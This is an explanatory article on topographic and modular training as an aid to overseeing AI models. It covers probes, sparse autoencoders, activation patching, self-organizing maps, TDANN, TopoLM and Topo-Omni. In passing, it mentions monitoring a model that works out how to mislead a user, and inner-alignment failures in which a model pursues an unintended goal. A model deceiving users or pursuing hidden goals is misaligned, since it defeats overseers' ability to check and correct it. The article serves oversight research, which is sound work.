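# Topographic and modular training as an aid to overseeing AI models

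## Why the layout of a network might matter to the people who check it

Topographic and modular training give an artificial neural network an internal order that ordinary training does not produce. Topographic methods place the network's units on a grid, usually a flat one, and train neighbouring units to do similar things. Modular methods divide the units into groups and train each group to specialize or to exchange little information with the others. Some researchers want such networks as models of the brain, and others hope they will need less computation. AI safety researchers are interested in them as an aid to oversight, because it would seem easier to inspect a model, correct it or remove a dangerous ability if the location of the relevant part were known.

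### Units, layers and tangled features

A unit, or artificial neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. The output for a given input is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, each taking its inputs from earlier ones, and the weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training starts with random parameters. An algorithm then repeatedly computes the loss, which measures how badly the network does on its examples, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Nothing in this procedure determines where in a layer a particular function ends up. Designers who want an orderly layout usually add a term to the loss that increases with disorder.

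Current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a long list of numbers that a stack of blocks then updates. Each block has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens, for instance from a name to a later pronoun. The MLP then processes each token's numbers separately through a wide hidden layer. The term "neurons" in a language model usually refers to the hidden units of its MLPs.

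Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that early researchers tried to read networks as if each unit stood for one thing, but found units that respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Such units are called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to one recognizable feature is called monosemantic. Attention heads, the parallel channels within attention, have the same problem, and whole layers are too coarse to treat as single parts.

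The usual explanation for units that lack a single meaning is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has units, as long as each feature is rarely active. For example, two units can carry three features if one feature activates unit A, another activates unit B, and a third activates both. If the first two features seldom occur together, then when both units are active, the third feature is nearly always present. But neither unit has a single meaning, because each responds to two features. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether networks literally work this way or superposition is merely a useful way to think about them.

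### The overseer's ordinary tools

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. The overseer gathers texts labeled, for example, as honest or deceptive, records the model's activations on each, and trains the classifier to predict the label from them. This takes few resources, but it finds only concepts that somebody thought to label. A probe that works also shows only a correlation, because the information can be present in the activations without affecting what the model does.

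A sparse autoencoder is a second network, fitted without labels after the main network has been trained. It turns a list of activations x into a longer list h = ReLU(Ex + b), then reconstructs x as x̂ = Dh + c, where E and D are weight matrices and b and c are biases. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give its loss as ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second is the sum of the absolute values of h's entries, weighted by λ, and it penalizes the use of many entries at once so that, ideally, each entry responds to one recognizable feature.

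The result leaves out some of the information in the activations. In one experiment that Sharkey and colleagues cite, researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, and GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Cirillo and colleagues also warn that the features may not include the concept an overseer needs.

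*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes activation patching, which tests whether particular activations cause a behaviour. The researcher runs the model on a clean input where the behaviour occurs and a corrupted input where it does not, copies chosen activations from the clean run into the corrupted one, and checks whether the behaviour returns. Cirillo and colleagues did this with a network that classifies sounds. While it processed a recording of rain, they inserted the output of one MLP from a run on a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed. In ablation, the researcher instead switches a part off, by setting its activations to zero or to their average over a dataset, and checks what stops working. Evidence for a mechanism is strongest when patching restores the behaviour, ablation removes it,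 and both effects hold on new examples.

### Monitoring, editing and removal

Monitoring means examining a model's internals to learn what it is doing, for example whether it is working out how to mislead a user. A more ambitious monitor would flag an ordinary-looking action that the model reached by an abnormal internal route, even if nobody could describe that route. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this requires confidence about what counts as one mechanism, which current tools do not provide. A network whose mechanisms were separate from one another might provide that confidence.

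Editing means changing one behaviour and little else. There are techniques for rewriting single facts in a language model, but critics have found flaws in a prominent one, ROME. Sharkey and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers have not yet found the right components to edit. Removal, which the literature mostly calls unlearning, means deleting a function, such as knowledge useful for making a biological weapon, while the rest of the model keeps working. Structure could help most directly with removal, because if the dangerous knowledge occupied a known block of parameters and nothing else, an overseer could set the block to zero.

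Monitoring a network, removing knowledge from it and editing it require different things of its structure, so a method can be good enough for one job and useless for another. Monitoring can work even when knowledge is scattered across the network, if some reliable trace of it passes through the place being monitored. Removal fails if a working copy survives elsewhere. The main danger in editing is that the part being changed also serves purposes that should stay as they are.

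### Neighbours and modules

In a topographically organized network, units with similar functions sit near each other. For example, sixteen units of an image classifier might be arranged on a four-by-four grid, with the units that respond to faces in one corner, those for hands beside them, and those for buildings at the far side. Function changes gradually across the grid, and the groups don't need borders between them. The face units may well be strongly connected to every other unit in the network.

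*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) defines structural modularity as the extent to which a network splits into sets of neurons with strong connections inside each set and weak ones between sets. For example, a network of six units is modular if the first three are strongly connected to each other, the last three are too, and only one weak link joins the two groups. Anyone with the weights can verify this without running the network.

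Functional modularity concerns what groups of units do, and establishing it requires an intervention. If switching off the first three units stops the network from recognizing the left-hand digit in a picture but doesn't affect how well it reads the right-hand digit, those units form a functional module for the left-hand digit.

A network's structural modules may not turn out to be functional ones. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this in about the simplest case possible. They built a network from two groups of 100 units and showed each group its own handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether the two had the same parity (both odd or both even). Each group could therefore specialize in its own digit and send the other a single bit. Béna and Goodman controlled p, the fraction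 of possible connections between the groups that were present, and computed a standard modularity score, Q = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p), which runs from 0 for a fully mixed network to ½ for two separate ones.

At Q = 0.35, where roughly 18% of the possible cross-connections exist, the groups showed little or no specialization. On two of the three measures, specialization began to rise only above Q = 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections remain. A later and broader study, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), again found weak specialization at Q scores above 0.4. Groups specialized more when they had few spare units, and less when one digit revealed a lot about the other. These are toy networks, and the exact thresholds should not carry over to a language model, but the results show that sparse wiring does not guarantee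 separate jobs. The number of connections is also a poor measure of communication, because two strong connections can cancel each other out and a single weak one can carry all the information the other group needs.

Two units can be said to do the same thing because they respond to similar inputs or because they affect the output in similar ways. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) grouped the hidden units of small image classifiers by each criterion, and the two groupings agreed poorly. This matters for oversight because someone monitoring a model mostly wants to know what a unit responds to, whereas someone editing it has to know how the unit affects the output.

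### Early proposals in alignment research

The idea of training models to be modular so that they are easier to check is several years old. In 2021, Filan and colleagues gave transparency as a motive for modularity, because an analyst could study the modules one by one and then combine the results into an account of the whole. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for this research, *Using GPT-N to Solve Interpretability of Neural Networks* proposed adding a loss term that rewards the kind of modularity found in well-designed software, then having a language model describe each module in plain language. This was meant to catch inner-alignment failures, in which a trained model pursues a goal other than the one its training was supposed to instil. The proposal argued that people can understand a small network given enough time, and that a modular network is a collection of small networks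 with limited connections between them. It anticipated that models trained this way would be somewhat less capable.

Later work had the same motive but used different methods. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) penalized the network for long connections, by analogy with the brain, where a longer nerve fibre uses more resources. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes a related attempt to train a network in which each neuron has a few dozen connections, instead of untangling a dense network in which each has thousands.

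*Selective modularity* is a research agenda built on gradient routing, a method in which the label of the data determines which parameters the data can update. The agenda is more modest in one respect, since it would isolate only a few functions that matter for safety and leave most of the network disorganized. This goal seems more plausible, because an overseer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of virology doesn't need a clear account of how it handles French grammar.

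### What has to be true for structure to help

All of these proposals rest on some version of the same chain of premises:

1. Training can put a chosen function into a known part of the network.
2. That part does what its label says, as interventions confirm.
3. Little of the function leaks into the rest of the network.
4. The cost, in lost ability and extra training, is bearable.
5. Overseers gain something that they could not get from an ordinary model with ordinary tools.

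Each premise can fail while the ones before it hold. The experiments with two digits show that a network can have a structure without the function it suggests. Leakage is a harder problem, because some functions may not be separable even in principle. *Selective modularity* raises the case of a model that should be good at biology but unable to help make a bioweapon, where the permitted and forbidden tasks require overlapping skills. Leakage is also hard to measure. The common test is to retrain the model briefly on the forbidden subject and see how fast the ability returns, but a fast return can mean either that the model still had the knowledge or that it learned it again during retraining.

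The same agenda includes the caveat that the structures with real safety value may be prohibitively expensive. Sharkey and colleagues report that many attempts at a related approach, training directly for interpretable activations, produced models that did not perform competitively, and that superposition returned anyway. However, sparse autoencoders are also expensive, and a developer who trains an orderly model from the start might save some of the cost of decoding a disorderly one.

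The premise about added value gets the least attention and is easy to believe without evidence. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier to split into clusters, then ran it with a single cluster switched on and with a single cluster switched off. One cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing trucks. But when they divided an ordinary network in the same way, its groups also specialized in particular classes. A claim of benefit therefore needs a comparison with an ordinary model and with whatever an overseer would otherwise do, such as using a plain probe for monitoring or data filtering (leaving dangerous material out of the training data) for removal.

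### Why rearranging units is not enough

Reordering the units in a hidden layer does not change the network's output if each unit keeps its weights and bias, which limits what layout can contribute. For example, a network might have one input x and two hidden units, A = ReLU(2x − 1) and B = ReLU(x + 3), with output 5A − 2B. For x = 2, the activations in order are 3 and 5, so the output is 15 − 10 = 5. If the units swap places and keep their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, the activations in order are 5 and 3, and the output is −10 + 15 = 5. (If the outgoing weights stayed in place, the output would be 25 − 6 = 19.) The output is likewise unchanged for every other input and for layers of any width. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the general identity: a layer's output is a sum with one term per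 unit, so the order of the units does not affect it.

Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes neither the task loss nor the common penalties on large weights, so ordinary training doesn't favor any arrangement. Liu and colleagues suspect that this symmetry is why artificial networks are less modular than brains. Adding a loss term that depends on the neurons' positions makes training favor some arrangements over others.

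The order of the units also makes no difference to what oversight tools can find. Suppose a probe on the two-unit network computes 4A − B, which gives 7 at x = 2. After the units are swapped, a probe with its two weights swapped also gives 7. Every probe on the original network has an equally accurate counterpart on the reordered one, so reordering doesn't change how well a newly fitted probe can do. A sparse autoencoder keeps the same features and loss if the columns of E, the rows of D and the entries of c are reordered to match. Ablating or patching a given set of units has the same effect wherever they are in the layout. So if a probe works better on a topographically trained model than on an ordinary one, training must have changed the activations themselves, not just their positions.

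Training with a layout term may well change what a network represents, as well as where its units sit. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, trained small vision transformers with varying pressure on neighbouring units to have similar weights. At the strongest setting, sparse autoencoders used 11% fewer features at a time than on the ordinary networks. Reordering the units could not produce that difference, so the representation itself had changed. It is less clear how much of the change was due to the layout term, because accuracy also fell, from 61.2% to 59.6%, and differences in accuracy accounted for much of the variation in the feature count across the nine networks. A score for how selectively single units respond to image classes, which also doesn't depend on the order of the units, was almost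 the same for the ordinary networks (0.234) and the most topographic ones (0.236).

A map that groups related units together is easier for a person to understand than a shuffled list, and someone looking for a function can search one region first. This saves work but adds no new information. Researchers can also make such a map without special training of the network, by computing a layout from the finished network's weights and activations, for instance with the self-organizing maps that Teuvo Kohonen introduced in the 1980s.

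## Self-organizing maps and their use on trained networks

### Kohonen's algorithm

The self-organizing map, which Kohonen published in 1982, arranges data on a grid so that similar items end up close together. Each grid position has a map unit, which holds a list of weights, one for each number describing a data item. The weights therefore mark a point in the same space as the data. Training moves these points until they cover the data, and it needs no labels. Unlike the neurons of an ordinary network, map units do not feed a later layer.

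The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Take one item x from the data.
2. Find the map unit whose weights are closest to x. This is the best-matching unit, or winner.
3. Move the winner's weights part of the way towards x, and move its neighbours on the grid by a smaller fraction of their own distance to x.
4. As training goes on, reduce the size of the moves and the width of the neighbourhood.

The update rule for map unit j is

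wⱼ ← wⱼ + α · hⱼ · (x − wⱼ)

where wⱼ stands for the unit's weights, α is the learning rate and hⱼ is the neighbour factor. A common choice is hⱼ = exp(−dⱼ²/2σ²). Here dⱼ is the distance from the winner in grid positions, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The winner itself has d = 0 and a factor of 1. With σ = 1, a unit one place away has a factor of about 0.61.

Suppose three map units in a row have the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the input is 0.6, the learning rate is 0.5 and σ is 1. The middle unit wins, because 0.5 is closest to 0.6, and it moves to 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.55. Its neighbours move with a neighbourhood factor of 0.61, the left one to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.61 × 0.4 ≈ 0.32 and the right one to 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.61 × (−0.3) ≈ 0.81. All three are now closer to the input, and both neighbours are closer to the winner. The factor would be only 0.14 for a unit two places from the winner,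 or for an immediate neighbour once σ had shrunk to 0.5.

The neighbourhood starts wide so that whole regions of the map move together and settle into a rough order, then shrinks so that single units can adjust to local detail. In *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, Doshi and Konkle (2023) trained a map of 20 × 20 units, starting with a neighbourhood width of 10, half the side of the map, and a learning rate of 0.3. Both fell steadily towards zero over 100 passes through 50,000 photographs.

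### Maps of what a vision network has learned

Doshi and Konkle ran each photograph through AlexNet, an image classifier that had already been trained, and recorded the 4,096 activations of its second-to-last layer. They gave their map these activations rather than the photograph itself, so each map unit had 4,096 weights. AlexNet's own parameters stayed fixed.

They then tested the map with pictures from brain-scanning experiments. Animals and inanimate objects activated different large areas of the map, as did things that are big and small in real life. The map also had compact clusters for faces and for scenes. Maps of an untrained AlexNet and of raw pixels lacked the large divisions, so those divisions must have come from what AlexNet had learned. For neuroscience, the result suggests that a face region can appear without a mechanism dedicated to faces, if a general-purpose representation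 is laid out smoothly on a surface.

The map also differed from the brain in having a distinct cluster for cars and no clear region for bodies. In *Principles governing the topological organization of object selectivities in ventral temporal cortex*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) had found body regions in a map of AlexNet, which they made by reducing the network's final layer to four dimensions and fitting the map to those. Doshi and Konkle attribute some of the disagreement to different methods of analysis. In their own map, body-selective units became more evident when they left faces out of the comparison, and these units were in the same place as the face units. Whether a map shows a region for a category therefore depends partly on which other categories the analyst compares it with.

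The map also depends on the settings used to fit it. Zhang and colleagues fitted maps to the same network, AlexNet, with different neighbourhood widths, keeping each width constant during training. At the smallest widths, neighbouring map units had unrelated preferences. Wider neighbourhoods produced many pinwheels, in which preferences rotate around a central point, and the widest produced a single large one. They preferred a width of 6.2, which they matched to the reach of nerve fibres in the human temporal lobe. Someone inspecting a language model would have no such biological basis for choosing a width.

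Neuroscientists still use the technique. In 2026, *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* reported orderly Kohonen maps for trained models of vision, touch and hearing.

### Reading an agent's internal states

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind used Kohonen maps for a purpose closer to oversight. They had trained an agent to play many different games in a simulated 3D world and wanted to know what information its network held during play. They recorded 30,000 episodes and fitted separate maps to three modules: a recurrent memory, a module that encodes the current goal, and an attention module that combines the two.

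Next they chose yes-or-no properties of the game, such as whether the agent was holding an object. For each map unit, they computed how often each property was true in the states where that unit won. They counted a property as represented in a module if they could guess it from the winning unit alone with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on true and false cases, so always guessing "no" scores 50%.

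The memory module's map showed whether the agent was holding an object and whether the episode had just begun. The goal module's map showed neither, but both reappeared in the attention module. The agent's network also represented whether the agent was earning reward. Reward was never an input, so the network had to compute this from the image and the stated goal. When a goal could be met in more than one way, none of the three maps showed the state of every relevant condition, and Stooke and colleagues concluded that the agent attends mainly to the option it is pursuing.

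The positive findings are more secure than that last one, because a map assigns each state to one of a limited number of units and loses finer differences. A probe trained directly on the activations might find a property that the map misses. But training a probe requires labels, while a map needs them only after training, and the same map can be used to study any number of properties.

d'Aquin (2023), in *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, looked for a number that would express how strongly a layer represents a concept. He fitted a map of 15 × 15 units to each layer and counted how often each map unit won, first over the whole dataset and then over the examples of one concept. Of the four measures he tried, he settled on relative entropy, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), where pᵢ is unit i's share of wins for the concept and qᵢ its share for all the data. If the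 concept's examples are spread over the map like everything else, the result is zero. If four units share the data equally and one of them wins every example of the concept, it is log 4, or about 1.39.

One of his test networks read painters' biographies and predicted, with 72.6% accuracy, whether a major museum displayed their work. Painters from Florence stood out in its last hidden layer, which suggests that the network used their origin, or something correlated with it, to make the prediction. Painters from Antwerp and New York stood out in the first layer, probably because their biographies use distinctive words. In a second network, which estimated people's ages from photographs, ethnicity had a higher relative entropy than gender on average. d'Aquin warns that this may be because the ethnic groups in the dataset had different age distributions.

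His measure exaggerates how distinctive small groups are. Some of the painter categories had only about 30 members. Thirty painters can occupy at most 30 of the map's 225 units, so even 30 picked at random would look unlike the dataset as a whole. Comparing a small category with a large one would require a baseline of random groups of the same sizes. Like a probe, the measure also detects only correlation. An overseer who suspected that the network was relying on Florence would still have to intervene on the activations to find out.

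### Maps of the units themselves

All the maps so far place inputs or moments of play on the grid. A map can also place the network's own units, with each unit described by its average activation on various groups of inputs. Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) did this in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* so that people without expertise in machine learning could compare a network's activity on different classes, much as a doctor compares maps of electrical activity across the scalp.

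Krug and colleagues tried eleven layout methods on a digit classifier with 128 hidden units. The self-organizing map had the weakness of splitting sets of units that were active together into several separate regions, because nothing in Kohonen's rule stops distant parts of the grid from becoming similar. The best pictures came from UMAP, a newer technique for flattening high-dimensional data, followed by a step that spaced the units evenly. So Kohonen's method is not the obvious choice for this kind of map. Krug and colleagues present the maps as a way to spot errors and biases, and leave correcting the model to other methods.

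*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors, 2026) works at a much larger scale, sorting the 1.1 million MLP units of the language model Qwen3.8-27B by how much each responds to language, topic or abstract patterns such as the tipping point. Nordfors does not disclose how he built the maps. Few units had a single role. When he switched off the roughly 4% of units that he associated with tipping points, the model no longer recognized the pattern in a text on collapsing ecosystems but still named ecology as the subject. Switching off the same number of random units had no such effect. However, with the tipping-point units off, the model also called the ecology nonsense and its terms invented, so the ablation disturbed more than the intended pattern.

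### What a fitted map leaves unchanged

None of these maps alters the network it describes. Doshi and Konkle note that their map shows the structure of features AlexNet has already learned and does not influence the learning. Deleting the map would not change how AlexNet classifies any image, and neither would reordering its units.

This limits what an overseer can do with such a map. Each unit on Doshi and Konkle's map is a weighted combination of 4,096 AlexNet units, so the map's face region does not correspond to a particular place in AlexNet. An overseer who wanted AlexNet to stop recognizing faces could not use that region to find a block of parameters to set to zero. A map of the network's own units does identify actual parts of the network, but mapping those parts does not make them less entangled.

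Monitoring is a more promising use, since an overseer could track which map unit wins as the model runs and notice when the model enters a state with a known meaning. The overseer would also have to check how closely the state matches the winning unit, because some unit always wins, even when the state is unlike anything in the data used to fit the map.

### Bringing the neighbourhood into training

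Tan, Khan and Guan (2020), in *Locality Guided Neural Networks for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, applied Kohonen's idea while the network was still learning. They worked with convolutional networks, image classifiers whose units are filters that scan the whole picture for a pattern. They assigned the filters of each layer to positions on a grid, for example 64 filters on an 8 × 8 grid. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each parameter should change, then ran as usual. But before applying the changes, they blurred them across the grid:

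wⱼ ← wⱼ + α · Σₖ h(j − k) · gₖ

Here gₖ is the change that ordinary training would make to filter k, before scaling by the learning rate α, and h is a neighbour factor like Kohonen's. The blur reached only the eight surrounding filters and had a width of 0.5, so each filter receives about 14% of the change of each filter directly beside it and about 2% of the change of each diagonal neighbour. Because each filter's own change still outweighs its neighbours' combined contribution, a small enough step still lowers the loss.

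The design omits the competition for a winner, which is half of Kohonen's algorithm. Tan and colleagues first tried to include it, but it slowed learning so much that they dropped it. The remaining rule also creates less order than the original. Kohonen's update pulls neighbours towards the same point, whereas a shared change moves them in the same direction without bringing them closer together.

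They tested the method on two sizes each of two standard architectures, VGG and Wide ResNet, using CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They ran each configuration from five saved starting points and reported the median accuracy. They also tried several variants, such as a blur that faded during training, and the table gives the best variant for each network.

| Network | Ordinary training | Best locality-guided variant |
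|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.96% | 70.17% |
| VGG-19 | 72.01% | 72.46% |
| Wide ResNet 16-8 | 78.87% | 79.12% |
| Wide ResNet 28-10 | 80.62% | 81.08% |

Gains of less than half a percentage point, over five runs and with the best of several variants selected, are weak evidence that mild blurring improves accuracy, though they are better evidence that it does little or no harm. Validation accuracy fell by more than two points when Tan and colleagues strengthened the blurring by enlarging the window from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 filters. The method adds very little computation during training and none when the finished network runs.

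The blurring produced visible order. In the first layer of VGG-19, filters for similar colours and edges sat together, whereas in the ordinary network they were scattered. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-11, the three filters that Tan and colleagues illustrate had weights strongly correlated with those of their direct neighbours. Such correlations were rare in the ordinary network.

To test whether the clusters meant anything, Tan and colleagues averaged that layer's activations over 100 test images each of pine, maple and palm trees. One cluster was active for all three, although the network had learned them as separate classes. They had first picked out a different cluster because computer-generated images of what its filters respond to looked like trees, but that cluster responded only slightly to the real trees. A person using the map to find tree filters by appearance would therefore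 have looked first at the wrong cluster. Tan and colleagues did not switch off either cluster, so it is unknown whether the network needed them to recognize trees. They also observed that similar filters tended to form several small clusters instead of one, and suggested that restoring Kohonen's competition might bring them together.

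## Training neighbouring units to respond alike

One way to make neighbouring units respond alike is to measure how similar their responses are and add a penalty to the loss when they differ. This is more direct than Tan and colleagues' blurring, which doesn't require neighbouring filters to end up similar. The penalty method was developed mostly to find out why brains have maps.

### Short wiring and the TDANN

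Nerve fibres take up space and use energy, so a brain can be smaller and use less power if neurons that work together are close together. According to one theory, this is why the visual cortex has orderly maps, including patches that respond most strongly to faces or places. Hyodong Lee and colleagues introduced the topographic deep artificial neural network (TDANN) in 2020 as a model of such patches. *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization* (Margalit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extended the model to earlier stages of vision.

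They started with ResNet-18, an image network, and gave the units of nearly every layer fixed positions on a flat sheet. The training loss is

total loss = task loss + Σₖ αₖ · SLₖ

where SLₖ is the spatial loss of layer k and αₖ is its weight. The spatial loss compares two lists with one entry for each pair of units. The first, r, contains the correlations between the two units' activations over a batch of images. The second, D, contains their closeness, defined as 1/(distance + 1).

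Lee's version was the average of |r − D|, which pushes the correlation r between each pair of units towards a fixed value, their closeness D. This fails on small sheets because, if no two units are more than 1 millimetre apart, closeness never falls below 0.5, and the loss pushes every pair towards a correlation of at least 0.5. Margalit and colleagues instead used 1 − corr(r, D), which only pushes correlation to rise and fall with closeness.

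Convolutional networks present another difficulty because they copy each filter across the whole picture. Changing one copy changes them all, so a random layout would probably rule out smooth maps. Margalit and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary ResNet-18 first. They placed its units according to the part of the picture each one sees, then swapped pairs of units when this brought correlated units closer together. Finally, they froze the positions, reset the weights and trained again with the spatial loss.

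With α = 0.25, a late layer developed patches for faces, places and other categories, similar in number and size to those in the human brain. The accuracy of a simple classifier using the network's output fell from 48.5% to 43.9%. The patches also depended on the training task. The main TDANN learned without labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture. A version trained to name objects had no category patches at the same spatial weight, so the spatial loss alone doesn't determine which functions cluster.

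The spatial loss also changed what the units represented. Effective dimensionality, roughly the number of independent ways a layer's activations vary, fell from 27.8 to 13.2 in the late layer. That is closer to the human figure of 16.7, but it means the units duplicate one another more. In an early layer, 20–31% of units were sharply tuned to the orientation of edges, compared with 35–50% without the spatial loss. Neither change obviously helps someone inspecting the model, who would like each unit to have a distinct, well-defined function.

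Margalit and colleagues trained the network without an objective to shorten its wiring, then estimated the length of fibre needed to connect the active units of adjacent layers. As the spatial weight rose, both this length and the network's accuracy fell. Shorter wiring matters in a brain, but on an ordinary AI chip a connection uses the same resources wherever its ends sit on an imaginary sheet.

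### How TopoLM works

In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) applied the same principle to a language model. The model, also called TopoLM, resembles GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. It has 12 blocks and was trained on 10 billion tokens of web text to predict the next token. Its units are the 784 numbers that each attention or MLP layer outputs per token, arranged on a 28 × 28 grid. The hidden neurons inside the MLPs, which interpretability researchers often study, have no positions on the grid.

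The spatial loss for each layer is

SL = ½(1 − corr(r, d))

where r contains the pairwise correlations between activations and d the inverse distances. Distance here is the larger of the horizontal and vertical separations. The factor of ½ keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose units A, B and C are in a row. The pairs AB, BC and AC have distances 1, 1 and 2, so their inverse distances are d = (1, 1, 0.5). If their correlations are r = (0.8, 0.8, 0.2), they match the pattern of d perfectly and the loss is 0. If the correlations are (0.2, 0.8, 0.8), A resembles the distant C more than its neighbour B, corr(r, d) is −0.5 and the loss is 0.75. Correlations of (0.08, 0.08, 0.02) also give a loss of 0, because the loss depends on the pattern of the correlations and not on their size. A low spatial loss therefore shows that near units are more alike than far ones, but not that near units are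 very alike.

A layer of 784 units has 306,936 pairs. To save computation, Rathi and colleagues picked five random neighbourhoods per layer at each training step and averaged their losses. Each neighbourhood extends five places in every direction from its centre, so it contains at most 121 units and 7,260 pairs. The loss never compares units on opposite sides of the grid, so the same function can form several clusters far apart, and an inspector who finds one can't assume that it is the only one.

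Rathi and colleagues also shuffled the units' grid positions separately for each layer. In a transformer, every layer adds its outputs to the token's running list of numbers, entry by entry. If entry 5 had the same grid position in every layer, one layer could form a smooth pattern and later layers could keep the spatial loss low just by repeating it. After shuffling, entry 5 might be in a corner of one layer's grid and near the centre of the next, so a pattern that is smooth on the first grid is scattered on the second. When they trained a version without shuffling, the same pattern of verb and noun clusters did spread through the whole network.

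TopoLM shuffles unit positions in each layer so that a function doesn't appear in the same place throughout the model, because the brain's hierarchy differs from a transformer's. But an inspector might prefer the unshuffled model, where a function would be in the same place in every layer. TopoLM has 24 separate maps, two per block, and finding a cluster on one gives no clue to its position on the next.

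### The functional localizer and the clusters it finds

Rathi and colleagues borrowed the functional localizer from brain imaging to find TopoLM's language units. Language areas are in slightly different places in different people, so neuroscientists locate them separately in each person. They scan the person during reading of sentences and strings of made-up words, then mark the places that respond more to the sentences.

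Rathi and colleagues gave TopoLM 160 sentences and 160 strings of non-words, all twelve items long. They tested each unit for a difference in activation between the two sets, correcting for the number of tests. To outline a cluster, they started with the most selective unit and kept adding the most selective neighbour until no neighbour passed the test. They discarded clusters of fewer than ten units.

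This produced several language clusters, most of which responded alike to new material. The brain's language areas respond more to sentences than to the same words in scrambled order, but TopoLM's clusters did not. They may therefore be responding to familiar words rather than sentence structure, which would make "language" an imprecise label. The ordinary model had the same shortcoming, so the spatial loss is probably not the cause.

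A second contrast, between verbs and nouns, used words from a brain-imaging study. Rathi and colleagues measured the clustering with Moran's I:

I = (N/W) · Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is unit i's preference for verbs over nouns, x̄ is the average preference and N is the number of units. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if units i and j touch, including at the corners, and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of these weights. A random arrangement scores about 0 and a very smooth one scores close to 1. TopoLM scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the same model trained without the spatial loss and 0.96 for the human brain.

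Brain scanners average over many neurons, so Rathi and colleagues also blurred the models' activations to imitate a scan. Blurring raised TopoLM's score from 0.48 to 0.81 and the ordinary model's from 0.11 to 0.60. The unblurred scores are the relevant ones for oversight, because someone with access to the model can read every unit exactly.

The score also depended on the choice of words. It was 0.80 for concrete words such as "goose" and "knit" but only 0.23 for abstract ones such as "clue" and "heal". The brain shows a similar difference, which supports TopoLM as a model of the brain. But an inspector who labelled a region "verbs" after testing only concrete verbs would be wrong about many abstract ones.

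A smooth map may also fail to show the distinction the analyst is looking for. Rathi and colleagues ran the verb–noun contrast on the language model from *Topoformer* (2025), which restricts connections on a grid instead of adding a spatial loss. Its map was smoother than TopoLM's, scoring 0.66, but only about a tenth of its units reliably distinguished verbs from nouns.

### What the spatial loss costs TopoLM

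Rathi and colleagues trained an otherwise identical model with the spatial weight set to zero. The table compares the two models. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the validation loss, expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely next tokens.

| Measure | TopoLM | Without spatial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (lower is better) | 3.075 | 2.966 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 21.6 | 19.4 |
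| BLiMP | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| GLUE | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Brain-Score | 0.78 | 0.80 |

BLiMP tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Guessing scores 0.50, so TopoLM lost about a fifth of the ordinary model's margin over chance. GLUE involves further training on each of its tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. Rathi and colleagues suggest that TopoLM did better on GLUE because keeping the spatial loss during this training reduced overfitting. Brain-Score measures how well a model's activations predict brain recordings from people reading or listening to language.

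Rathi and colleagues describe this as "virtually no cost", which is reasonable for a brain model, but an 11% higher perplexity would matter to a company selling a language model. The increase would also be hard to avoid by giving the spatial loss less weight, because weights below the chosen 2.5 produced too little order. However, the comparison involves small models, and the increase could be different in larger ones.

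### One sheet for vision, hearing and language

TopoLM has a separate map for each layer and was trained from random parameters. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) describes Topo-Omni, which has a single map for all its layers and was built from a pretrained model. That model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, has about 3 billion parameters and accepts text, images and sound. Topo-Omni has a 32-layer vision encoder, a 32-layer audio encoder and a 36-layer language module, arranged on one sheet with vision and audio side by side and language above. Neighbourhoods can cross the borders between layers and between modules, so the spatial loss can organize together units that TopoLM would put on separate maps.

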